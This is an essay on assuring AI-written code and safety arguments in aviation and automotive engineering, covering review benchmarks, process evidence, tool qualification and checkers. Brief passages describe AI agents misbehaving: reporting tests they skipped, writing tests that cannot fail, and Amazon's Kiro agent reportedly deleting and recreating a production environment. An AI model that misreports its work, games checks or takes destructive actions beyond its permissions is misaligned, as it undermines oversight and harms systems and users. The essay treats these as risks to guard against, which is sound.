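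Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective. A reviewer that catches a third of the defective changes and rejects no sound ones will accept 967 changes, 67 of them defective. The false acceptance rate, meaning the share of accepted artefacts that violate the specification, is then about 7%, compared with 10% without review. This improvement is far too small to justify relying on the accepted changes. *CR-Bench-v2* likewise concludes that agents should assist human reviewers and should not decide by themselves what gets merged.

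False alarms are harder to measure. In the same benchmark, 78.0% of comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful. The other 22% is only a rough guide to the false alarm rate, because some of those comments may have been true but trivial. The tool found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by the quality of its comments might be satisfied with it and never learn about the defects it missed.

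These detection rates could be too high or too low. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, decided which defects were detectable enough to include, and it may have left out some that a person would have caught. On the other hand, two of the three review setups couldn't run code or use other tools, and agents that can might find more.

AI systems seem to struggle with longer reviews. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on 2,269 real review tasks in which the code changed over several rounds of comments. It reports high rates of false positives and false negatives, which it attributes to weaknesses specific to multi-round review.

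AI might still improve review by helping people find more problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which agents do much of the work and people keep the main decisions. But it cites a finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues and no additional serious ones, possibly because the tool drew their attention to the easier problems.

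### Can AI review a safety argument?

Assurance cases also need reviewers, and can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Human reviewers facing that much material may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four language models. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also invented problems and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people were still necessary. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which measures the share of flaws a model found. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

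Doing better is hard partly because experts disagree about what counts as a good criticism. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 AI-written challenges to two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had rated how well each challenge stated what was wrong, where and why. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The lowest value was for the reasons given in the cruise-control challenges. The experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75, but both used the top rating so often that chance alone would have produced about as many matches.

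Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the challenges that the experts had rated alike. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. This result shows that software can learn to imitate the experts' ratings, but not that the challenges were sound or that the AI had found the flaws that mattered. A test can often settle whether a reported defect in code is real, but there is no such test for an argument that ice will not affect both altitude sensors. Measuring how often AI review misses flaws in safety arguments would therefore first require a set of arguments with agreed flaws.

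### Making the second reviewer more independent

Many teams have not tried to separate the reviewer from the author. In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in making self-review look like a problem.

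The survey also found that 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch defects the AI missed, because those are never flagged. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most would have trouble telling whether AI review was working.

The simplest change is to start a fresh session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the artefact. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this and several other changes on 30 AI-written artefacts containing 150 planted errors. Reviewing in a fresh session with the same model had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original conversation. The difference was not statistically significant, and both scores are low.

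Using a different model helped more. Two fresh reviews by the model that produced the work together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model scored no higher than the model that produced the work. The result needs to be replicated because Song's paper is a single-author preprint and some of the same-model records lack the original output.

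Song also varied what reviewers could see. Hiding the original request raised the F1 scores of the two weaker outside models by two or three points and made almost no difference to the strongest. Song didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. A reviewer needs to see the requirement to notice that a routine disconnects the autopilot at the wrong threshold, so it seems more sensible to show the requirement and hide the generator's explanation of how it was met. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers that could see previous conclusions confirmed them, which gives some support for hiding the explanation.

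An organisation could also change the reviewer's task. It could ask a model that hasn't seen the code to work out from the requirement what should happen when a sensor fails, and then compare the answer with the code, instead of asking whether the altitude comparison is correct. None of these studies tested that approach, or how much an AI review gains from adding a different method, such as running the code or using a checker with fixed rules. Adding a different method seems more promising than adding another language model, because a fixed rule doesn't have blind spots from training data. But any method that takes the requirement as given will miss errors in it.

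An organisation that plants known defects to test its reviewers can also measure how independent they are by recording which defects each one misses. Suppose it plants 200, each of two reviewers misses 60, and 40 of the misses are the same. Each reviewer's miss rate is then 0.3, and the rate at which both miss the same defect is 0.2. Rearranging the earlier formula gives φ = (0.2 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.52. If the organisation had assumed independence, it would have expected 18 of the 200 defects to get past both reviewers, instead of 40.

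## What can evidence about the process show?

A reviewer, whether a person or an AI system, judges the artefact itself. An organisation can also examine what wrote the artefact, from which requirement, with which checks and on whose approval. Process-based assurance treats a record that people followed a prescribed process as evidence that the product is sound. Some facts are available only from such a record. Finished code, for example, does not show whether the people who tested it were independent of the people who wrote it.

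### Why standards prescribe how people work

Aviation relies on process evidence because its regulators want failure rates that are too low to measure. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation for the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on catastrophic failures. A fleet of 100 aeroplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, would fly about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aeroplane has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each must have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to be expected during the life of the fleet.

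A single test rig would take about 114,000 years to run for 10⁹ hours. Even after years of airline service, the Airbus A320 family had accumulated only 10⁸ hours when Rushby considered its record in *Explaining Certification*. He concluded that, without other information, this record could show only that the family's catastrophic failure rate was probably no worse than 10⁻⁸ per hour. He suggests that software assurance provides the missing information.

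DO-178C sets objectives for developers' work, such as planning it, controlling changes, tracing requirements and testing the executable code, but doesn't prescribe how to write the program. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* sorts these objectives by their role in an explicit argument for the software. Some bear directly on correctness, such as the objective that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. Others give grounds for confidence, such as the objective that tests exercise the software's statements. Software can be correct even if some statements were never tested, but engineers then have less reason to believe that it is. The rest provide context, such as the objective that the project's activities are defined.

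| Level | Correctness | Confidence | Context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 36 | 14 | 71 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 14 | 69 |
| C | 18 | 31 | 14 | 63 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 |

The sorting was preliminary, and Holloway's total for Level C is one higher than the figure from Ansys. Still, 26 of the 45 objectives that separate Level D from Level A concern confidence, so the two levels differ mainly in how much reason developers must give for believing that the software is right.

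Independent review adds confidence in a similar way. When a second engineer checks the altitude comparison and finds nothing wrong, the code stays the same, but two people would have had to miss any error in it.

### From a good process to a good product

Suppose a team meets every objective for the altitude-hold software. A regulator can conclude from this that the software is safe enough only if they believe that the team did what its records describe, that those activities remove the faults that matter, and that software with so few faults left will rarely fail.

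Any of these beliefs could be wrong. A signed review form looks the same whether the reviewer studied the routine for an hour or approved it without reading it. The activities may also miss important faults, because they check the software against requirements that come from elsewhere. Holloway notes that DO-178C assumes the requirements are valid, so a team could follow the process perfectly and still deliver a routine that doesn't account for ice.

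The last belief raises what Rushby calls a conundrum. The objectives concern correctness, while the criticality levels correspond to tolerable rates of failure. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures, since a single fault might cause a failure on every flight or once in a century.

Rushby's answer, which builds on work by other reliability researchers, is to ask how likely the software is to be perfect. Perfect software never suffers a safety failure, however long people use it. The standard of perfection is what the requirements should have been, so software that faithfully implements a bad requirement is imperfect. For any one occasion on which the software has to act:

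P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor, the chance of imperfection, to 1. They then require enough random testing to show that the second factor, the chance that imperfect software fails, is below a threshold, typically 10⁻³. If they accepted process evidence that the chance of imperfection was below one in ten, testing would only have to show 10⁻² to reach the same result. Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so all the assurance has to come from evidence about the process. At Level A, that evidence would have to show that the chance of imperfection is around one in a billion.

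Rushby doubts that DO-178B, the version then in use, achieved this. From the incidents on record, he guesses that recent aircraft software failed at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If testing of the whole aircraft had already established a factor of 10⁻³, the process might have contributed only 10⁻⁴. He admits that this is a simplification, which among other things ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. But 10⁻⁴ is a far more believable figure for a set of working practices than 10⁻⁹.

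### What the safety record supports

There is little direct evidence that following the process produces better software. Aircraft companies don't publish their internal data, so researchers learn about flaws mostly from reports of the incidents they cause. Researchers can't easily compare projects that followed a particular objective with similar ones that skipped it.

The reasoning behind the objectives is also largely unstated because, as Rushby points out, the committees that write standards generally don't record their arguments. In his slides for *Scientific Certification*, he complains that this approach offers no causal or evidential link from processes to goals.

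His example is a Level A objective that requires tests derived from the requirements to cover the code's branches to a demanding standard. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, and it exposes code that the program can never reach. If a developer substitutes a method that only tests thoroughly, the other two benefits are lost, perhaps without anyone noticing. An organisation that replaces human review with AI review could similarly lose the engineers' shared understanding of the design.

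Defenders of the process can reply that it works. When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. Terrain warning systems had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had once accounted for half of all aviation deaths. Holloway considers the evidence for the standard's success quite strong, though he complains that its rationale is missing.

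In 2005 a software error on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 allowed a unit that measures the aircraft's motion to accept data from a failed accelerometer. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* reports that the aircraft then made manoeuvres nobody had commanded, and that the tests had not considered every possible input.

It is harder to say how much the process contributed to the good results. Rushby lists several other likely contributors. Investigators study every accident and incident, new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, and a few experienced companies with a culture of safety do most of the work. Much of the oversight is done by engineers who know the systems well and are approved by the FAA but employed by the developers. In 2011, Rushby was already worried that companies were outsourcing software to places without that culture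 of safety.

The safety record is therefore good evidence that experienced aircraft companies using DO-178B implement their requirements reliably, but much weaker evidence that the standard's objectives would work with a different kind of author.

### When the author is an AI system

A manager who has seen an engineer write ten good control routines can reasonably expect the eleventh to be good. Ten good routines from a language model give less support for that expectation. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) warns that small changes in the wording of a request can cause large changes in the output, often in ways that people find unintuitive. For example, a generator might handle the altitude comparison well when the request says "disagree" and badly when it says "diverge".

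Coding rules and review checklists also draw on experience with human mistakes, so a generator can satisfy them without having the qualities they indicate in a person. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested a coding assistant for automotive software at the company AUMOVIO. On simple pattern-matching checks, the generated C code scored better than production code by the company's engineers. The researchers attribute this to what the checks reward, not to better code. The models had been given the same rules in their instructions, and the checks could not follow how data moves through a program. Few violations might suggest that a human author was careful, but here they show little beyond conformity with the rules.

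An investigator can ask an engineer why the autopilot waits one second before disconnecting, and the engineer may remember a trial in which a shorter delay caused false alarms. An AI system can also give a reason, but the reason may be a plausible reconstruction that had no part in the original choice. Otten and colleagues note that language models offer limited insight into their reasoning and sources, whereas people in systems engineering are expected to justify every design decision.

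Work can improve from one project to the next only if its author stays much the same. Nearly twenty years separated DO-178B from DO-178C, which gave the industry time to learn what worked. An AI company may replace a model within months, and the new model may be better on average but worse at designing for failed sensors. The organisation would have to measure the new model's error rate, and any formal qualification of the old model would not automatically carry over.

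Paperwork loses some of its value as evidence when AI can generate it. A detailed hazard log used to suggest that somebody had spent days thinking about hazards, because writing one took that long. An AI system can write a similar document in a minute, whether or not anyone has considered the hazards.

In some ways, process evidence is easier to gather about AI than about engineers. An organisation can give a fixed version of a model the same task a hundred times and count its mistakes, which it can hardly do with an engineer. Software can also log everything an agent reads and every command it runs, whereas most of what engineers do while designing a routine leaves no trace.

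### A process record for AI work

Provenance is the documented origin and history of an artefact. Otten and colleagues point out that versions, authorship and accountability become harder to track when people can't tell whether a person or a machine produced the content. An organisation should therefore record provenance during the work, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. For the altitude comparison routine, an adequate record might contain the following.

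| Item | What to keep | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model, settings and surrounding agent software | Finding other work by a version with a known weakness |
| Instructions | The full request and any standing instructions | Separating the engineer's decisions from the generator's |
| Inputs | The requirement and its revision, and every file or page the agent read | Finding an outdated or mistaken source |
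| Tool actions | Commands, file changes and permissions | Noticing that the agent changed a test or a production setting |
| Failed attempts | Rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them | Judging how much the final pass is worth |
| Checks run | Tools, versions, settings and full results | Confirming that the checks covered the final version |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they examined | Establishing whether the approval was independent |

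Failed attempts are easy to leave out of the record, but they affect how much a passed test shows. Suppose a faulty routine has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the generator writes 20 faulty versions that pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An engineer who sees only the version that passed would trust the tests too much. The problem could be worse if the generator uses each failure to adjust the code to suit the tests.

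The record of an agent's work should not come only from the agent. An agent might skip a test and still report that it ran them all, so the software that carries out its commands should log them separately. Similarly, Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers run their assistant's rule checker directly, because they don't consider a check reliable if the agent can skip it. The organisation also needs a way to tie the record to the exact artefact, such as a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

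Keeping this much detail for every use of AI would be excessive. Otten and colleagues grade uses by how independently the model acts and how serious a wrong output could be, with more validation and oversight as the risk rises. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) also considers how observable the artefact is. A company might keep only the final text of a meeting summary that someone has read, but keep the full record for a flight-control routine that nobody has read.

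With a reliable record, an organisation can establish what happened, which system did it and which controls applied. A missing approval may be enough reason to reject a change. But even a complete record can't show that 200 feet is the right threshold, or that the routine can handle a dead sensor. To infer anything about the product's quality, the organisation also needs to know how often its process misses faults. It could measure this by planting defects, as it would to test its reviewers.

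### Amazon's outages

Amazon has had production failures in which AI tools played a disputed part. In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Four people told the *Financial Times* that it lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access permissions and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool. The interruption affected one service in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

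The two accounts disagree mainly about what to call the cause. An agent can choose a destructive action, and badly set permissions can let it carry that action out. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* also reported that the engineer had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During one six-hour incident, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. An internal document that Amazon prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The reference was removed before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

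Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user's error spread too widely. "Unrelated to AI" is an overstatement if the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. If Amazon's account is accurate, though, AI-written code did not break the website.

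NDTV, relaying a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, says that on 2 March customers saw incorrect delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, in an incident that its AI tool Q had partly triggered. This is presumably the incident with the outdated wiki. NDTV also reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process, but it doesn't link that change to AI. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the larger loss came after someone skipped the process entirely. A deployment system that rejected changes without a recorded approval would have stopped that change, or at least made someone look at it first.

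Such a system might not have prevented the 2 March incident. The engineer could have consulted an approved tool that read an official wiki, and a colleague could have approved the change, even though the wiki was out of date. A record of the inputs would at least have shown investigators which page the tool had used and how old that page was.

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two people to review their work, document each change and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both statements could be true if the rules applied to every change on those systems, whether or not AI was used. Two reviews for each change will take a lot of time from reviewers who may already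 be struggling to keep up.

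## Does the AI system have to be qualified as a tool?

An AI system needs tool qualification when a project relies on its output without fully verifying it. It usually needs none if people or other tools check everything it produces. *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330* (Ibrahim and Durak, 2021) describes this principle as common to all functional safety standards. It adds that qualification depends on how a team uses a tool, not on the tool itself. The same language model might therefore need no qualification on one project and the strictest kind on another.

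### How aviation sets the level

DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to do it. The makers of the altitude-hold software would start by listing every tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process DO-178C requires. If nobody verifies a tool's output, they match the tool to one of three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
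- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team claims credit only for the check it performs.

A program that proves properties of source code normally meets Criterion 3. If the team argues that the proof also makes some later check unnecessary, Criterion 2 applies. The criteria differ because DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row, and a team that claims credit under Criterion 2 removes one of them, as Pothon (2013) explains in the guide *DO-330/ED-215*.

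The criterion and the software's criticality level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The tool vendor Rapita Systems gives the full table:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

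At TQL-5, the team using the tool can qualify it without help from its maker. The team writes down what it needs the tool to do, installs the tool, tests it against those needs, and considers whether any known problems matter. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, someone must also describe all of the tool's functions and its architecture, and verify the tool against that description. At TQL-1, the work is close to what DO-178C requires for Level A flight software.

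Qualification applies only to a tool's use on a specific system. An AI company therefore couldn't sell a model already qualified for every aircraft, though it could supply evidence for each customer to use.

### How carmakers set the level

ISO 26262 asks for two judgments about a tool. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection depends on how confident the team is that something will prevent or catch the tool's erroneous output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the grades as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. The two judgments yield a tool confidence level (TCL):

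| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard names four methods: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of how the maker developed the tool, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. How strongly it recommends each depends on the function's safety level, according to itemis' *Tool qualification*. Ibrahim and Durak say DO-330 accepts only validation and development to a standard, although Pothon describes a way to use a tool's service history as supplementary evidence.

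Because the car method takes the surrounding checks into account, a tool's level can become wrong even if the tool doesn't change. If a carmaker's engineers read every line that a language model writes, the carmaker might reasonably claim TD1 and skip qualification. But if output then triples and more changes go through without human review, as happened at the company studied by He and colleagues, the claim no longer holds, and someone has to notice and reclassify the tool.

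### Three uses of a language model

The table below applies both schemes to an altitude-hold routine at Level A and to a comparable safety function in a car. On a real project, the developer would have to justify each classification to its certification authority or assessor.

| Use of the model | Aviation, Level A | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TI2; TCL3 if later checks would probably miss an error |
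| Writing the tests | Criterion 3, TQL-5; Criterion 2, TQL-4, if the tests also justify dropping another check | TI2; TCL2 or TCL3 unless someone checks the tests thoroughly |
| Suggesting review comments | None if a person still does the whole review; at least TQL-5 if the comments replace any of it | TI2; TCL1 if a full human review would catch what the model misses |

Full verification of the output would remove the need for qualification in every row. For tests, this means checking that the expected results are correct, as well as that the tests run. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes a test for a temperature conversion. The test gets its expected answer by calling the function it is testing, so it can never fail. A test written this way for the altitude routine would pass whether the autopilot disconnected at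 200 feet or at 2,000.

TI2 seems a more honest rating than TI1 for AI review comments, even if a person makes the decision. A carmaker would find TI1 hard to defend because automation bias may lead reviewers to read a line less carefully when it has no AI comment. The team could support a TD1 rating by having reviewers finish their own reading before they open the model's comments.

An AI reviewer of flight-control code could qualify at TQL-5, the lightest level, but it would still have to meet the needs that the team wrote down. If the team wrote "find the defects in this routine", current models would probably fail, judging by the results of *CR-Bench-v2*. A narrower need, such as reporting every comparison between feet and metres, would be easier to test. But the team could then claim credit only for that check, and a conventional analysis tool would probably do it more reliably.

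### A conventional code generator

A code generator is one kind of tool that can be qualified at TQL-1. Suppose an engineer draws the altitude comparison as a diagram, with blocks that subtract one altitude from the other, compare the difference with 200 feet and start a one-second timer. The generator turns each kind of block into source code by a fixed rule. Its requirements list all these rules, reviewers check that the rules are right, and testers check that the generator applies them correctly.

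According to Pothon, this can justify confidence that "what is in the model is in the code". The team can then claim credit for the six DO-178C objectives that otherwise call for reviewing the source code. It still has to analyse the code's longest running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file.

Qualifying the generator doesn't show that the diagram is right. If the engineer typed 2,000 instead of 200, even a perfect generator would carry the mistake into the code. But people can review the diagram, which fully determines what the code should do.

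This approach takes a lot of work. Pothon compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the flight software. The effort can be worthwhile because the team does some of the verification once, for the tool, instead of repeating it for every version of the software. That saving depends on the generator treating similar diagrams in the same way, so that tests on representative diagrams are evidence of how it handles the rest.

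### What a language model would have to show

**Stated requirements.** A team can easily write that a language model should produce C code that meets a given specification, but it can't list the rules by which the model turns a request into code, because nobody wrote any. The team also has trouble choosing representative tests. A conventional code generator applies the same translation rules to two diagrams with the same blocks, but a language model's output can change with the wording of a request, so a successful test of one request is little evidence about the next. This is probably the most serious obstacle to qualification, even if the model is very good on average.

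An organisation that runs its own copy of a model with fixed settings and hardware can get close to the repeatability expected under DO-178B. This helps less than it would with a conventional generator, because nearly every request in real work is new, and repeatable answers to old requests do not predict the answer to a new one.

At every qualification level, DO-330 requires the user to analyse how a tool's known problems affect its intended use. A compiler's maker might report that one optimisation goes wrong with one kind of loop, and engineers can then avoid that combination. An AI company might report that its model sometimes confuses units. That warning is useful, but engineers can't tell from it which requests will trigger the mistake. The organisation can estimate an error rate, but a rate doesn't identify specific errors to avoid.

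Keeping the tool's version frozen is the easiest demand to meet, provided the organisation controls the model. Under DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further changes only if its version, operational requirements and environment stay the same. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, while language models advance rapidly. A team could keep an old model for years, but it would give up improvements that might prevent more errors than the qualification did. A model that runs on its vendor's servers is riskier because the vendor may change or withdraw it.

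**Development evidence.** The stricter levels also require evidence about how the tool's maker built it, including detailed requirements and tests that exercise the tool's own code. An AI company could supply this for the program that runs its model, but that program executes much the same code for almost any request. The model's skill and mistakes depend on its trained weights, which this evidence would not cover.

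DO-330 allows alternative methods, such as testing every possible input or using formal proof. Neither looks practical for a model that accepts requests in ordinary English. Seres says that qualifying language models under DO-330 is not currently feasible. He works for Astra Labs, which sells an AI system for process assurance, and his slides offer little argument for the claim. Still, it seems right for a general-purpose model writing flight code. It is less clearly right for a small model with one narrow verification task at TQL-5, where the team needs no evidence about the model's development.

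### The exemption assumes full checking

In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) presented aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific with a paper on its approach to AI. EASA (2026) proposes that each area of aviation apply a risk-based test to the AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If nobody verifies the output in this way and people rely on it for work that affects safety, the tool should be qualified, and the greater the risk, the stricter the qualification.

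The paper sets out a position for discussion and isn't binding. The position closely follows existing practice for software tools. It matters because EASA gives AI no special exemption and applies the test to tools beyond software development. The test would be whether anyone fully checks the result, both for an AI system that calculates whether the actuator bracket will crack and for one that writes the comparison routine.

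Human reviewers often can't fully verify a large volume of AI work. The supervisor of the Bun port had no time to read all of it, and reading half would not have counted as full verification. An aircraft maker in that position couldn't claim the exemption based on human review. It also couldn't qualify the generator if the obstacles above are as serious as they look.

Other tools could check the output instead. EASA's wording doesn't say that a person must do the verification. Ibrahim and Durak describe an aviation precedent in which a team found TargetLink, a conventional code generator, too difficult to qualify. The team instead qualified two verification tools and used them to carry out the checks that DO-178C required on TargetLink's output. This could in principle work for a language model too, since the tools check the code regardless of what generated it.

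According to DO-330, a team using such an arrangement has to show that the qualified tools cover all the verification objectives for the output and that it has set them up correctly. It also has to rule out single errors that could affect both the unqualified generator and the qualified checker, and stop the generator from interfering with the checker. An arrangement that lets an AI agent edit the checker's settings would fail this last condition. If the same model wrote the checker and the code, a shared misunderstanding could make the checker miss errors in the code.

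Covering all the objectives is the hardest part. A program that enforces coding rules addresses only one of the six source-code objectives that a qualified generator can satisfy. Other tools can cover more, but the team has to give them a clear specification to check against. A person still has to check anything the tools don't cover.

The table of levels may also set too low a requirement for the checking tools. At Level A, a code generator needs TQL-1, while a tool that only checks code may need just TQL-5. This makes sense when other checks remain that could catch an error the tool misses. If nobody reads the code and nobody has qualified its generator, the assurance argument depends much more on the checking tools. An authority could reasonably say that the team is using them to justify dropping human review, which would put the tools under Criterion 2 and raise the level to TQL-4, and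 it might require more than that.

The same difficulty arises with cars. In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes using AI for software architecture, code, tests and reviews, with minimal human intervention. Conventional tools such as static analysis would validate the results, which would improve the AI tools' error-detection grades and so reduce the need to qualify them. But Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical, with no practical experience behind it.

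Errors in the checking tools may also go undetected. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* rates the company's testing tool, Reactis, as generally requiring TCL3, because in most uses the surrounding process would be unlikely to detect at least one of the tool's possible errors. A carmaker that uses such a tool to avoid qualifying a language model therefore still has a tool to qualify, though one that is much easier to qualify.

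A checker is easier to qualify if it is small. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a study for NASA, examined this idea using model checkers, which are complex programs that search a system's possible behaviour for violations of a property. It investigated whether a team could have the model checker write out its proof as a certificate, and then qualify only the separate program that checks the certificate. A language model could play a similar role by producing both the code and a proof, which a proof checker would check without assuming that either was correct. Assurance of the code would then depend on the checker's soundness and on the specification.

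Even conventional checking tools, such as formal methods tools, have rarely been qualified in this field, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors mathematically, calls the lack of DO-330 qualification the most significant gap it lists. The tool's developers would need to state its intended behaviour and limits, set up a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and ensure that projects use the qualified version. Because the tool is still developing quickly, each release that changes its capabilities might need requalification. Keeping to a fixed version is therefore a problem for checkers as well as AI systems, but the makers of checkers can at least say what a correct result would be.

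### Rules still in preparation

International standards bodies are working on guidance for AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), includes in its scope the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for developers to comply with.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. ISO/IEC lists the examples part as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In slides from June 2026, ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still described the standard as a draft, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may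 answer some of the questions above, but developers can't rely on it yet.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA made "trustworthy AI tools" a separate strand of its work for 2024 to 2027. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published a new draft of its AI concept paper for ten weeks of comment. Much of this guidance concerns learned models that operate in aviation, not AI that helps engineers design aircraft.

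The FAA accepts DO-330 in the same circular that accepts DO-178C. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains how it intends to develop methods for assuring AI, while *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to its own employees and contractors. *BWB and AI* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says that no FAA rule or circular covers AI-based aircraft design and that the agency can be expected to hold AI-generated designs to the existing safety and validation requirements. That is one firm's reading, but it is consistent with how the FAA approves an aircraft and its functions, regardless of who or what designed them. Until there is more specific guidance, a manufacturer that wants credit for AI-written flight code that no one has read has to make its case under DO-330, which dates from 2011.

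## When can an automatic check or a proof replace a human reader?

Some artefacts are much harder to produce than to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, an AI system or a guess.

Engineers already use this asymmetry on a larger scale. A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make a large logical formula true. If it finds them, anyone can check the result by substituting them into the formula. If it reports that none exist, nobody can confirm this from the answer alone, so many solvers also write out a certificate that another program can check. The NASA study explored this approach for model checkers. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that some of the programs that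 check these certificates have been formally proved correct.

### What soundness buys

A checker is sound if everything it accepts does meet the specification. To see what this is worth, suppose a generator gets a share *q* of its artefacts right, and a checker accepts a share *c* of the good ones and a share *a* of the bad ones. The false acceptance rate is then:

(1 − q)a / (qc + (1 − q)a)

For a sound checker, *a* is 0, so the false acceptance rate is 0 however poor the generator is. A poor generator still needs more attempts, though. The figures below assume that the attempts are independent and that the checker accepts every good artefact.

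| Artefacts the generator gets right | Average attempts per good artefact | False acceptance rate, sound checker | False acceptance rate, checker that accepts 1% of bad artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
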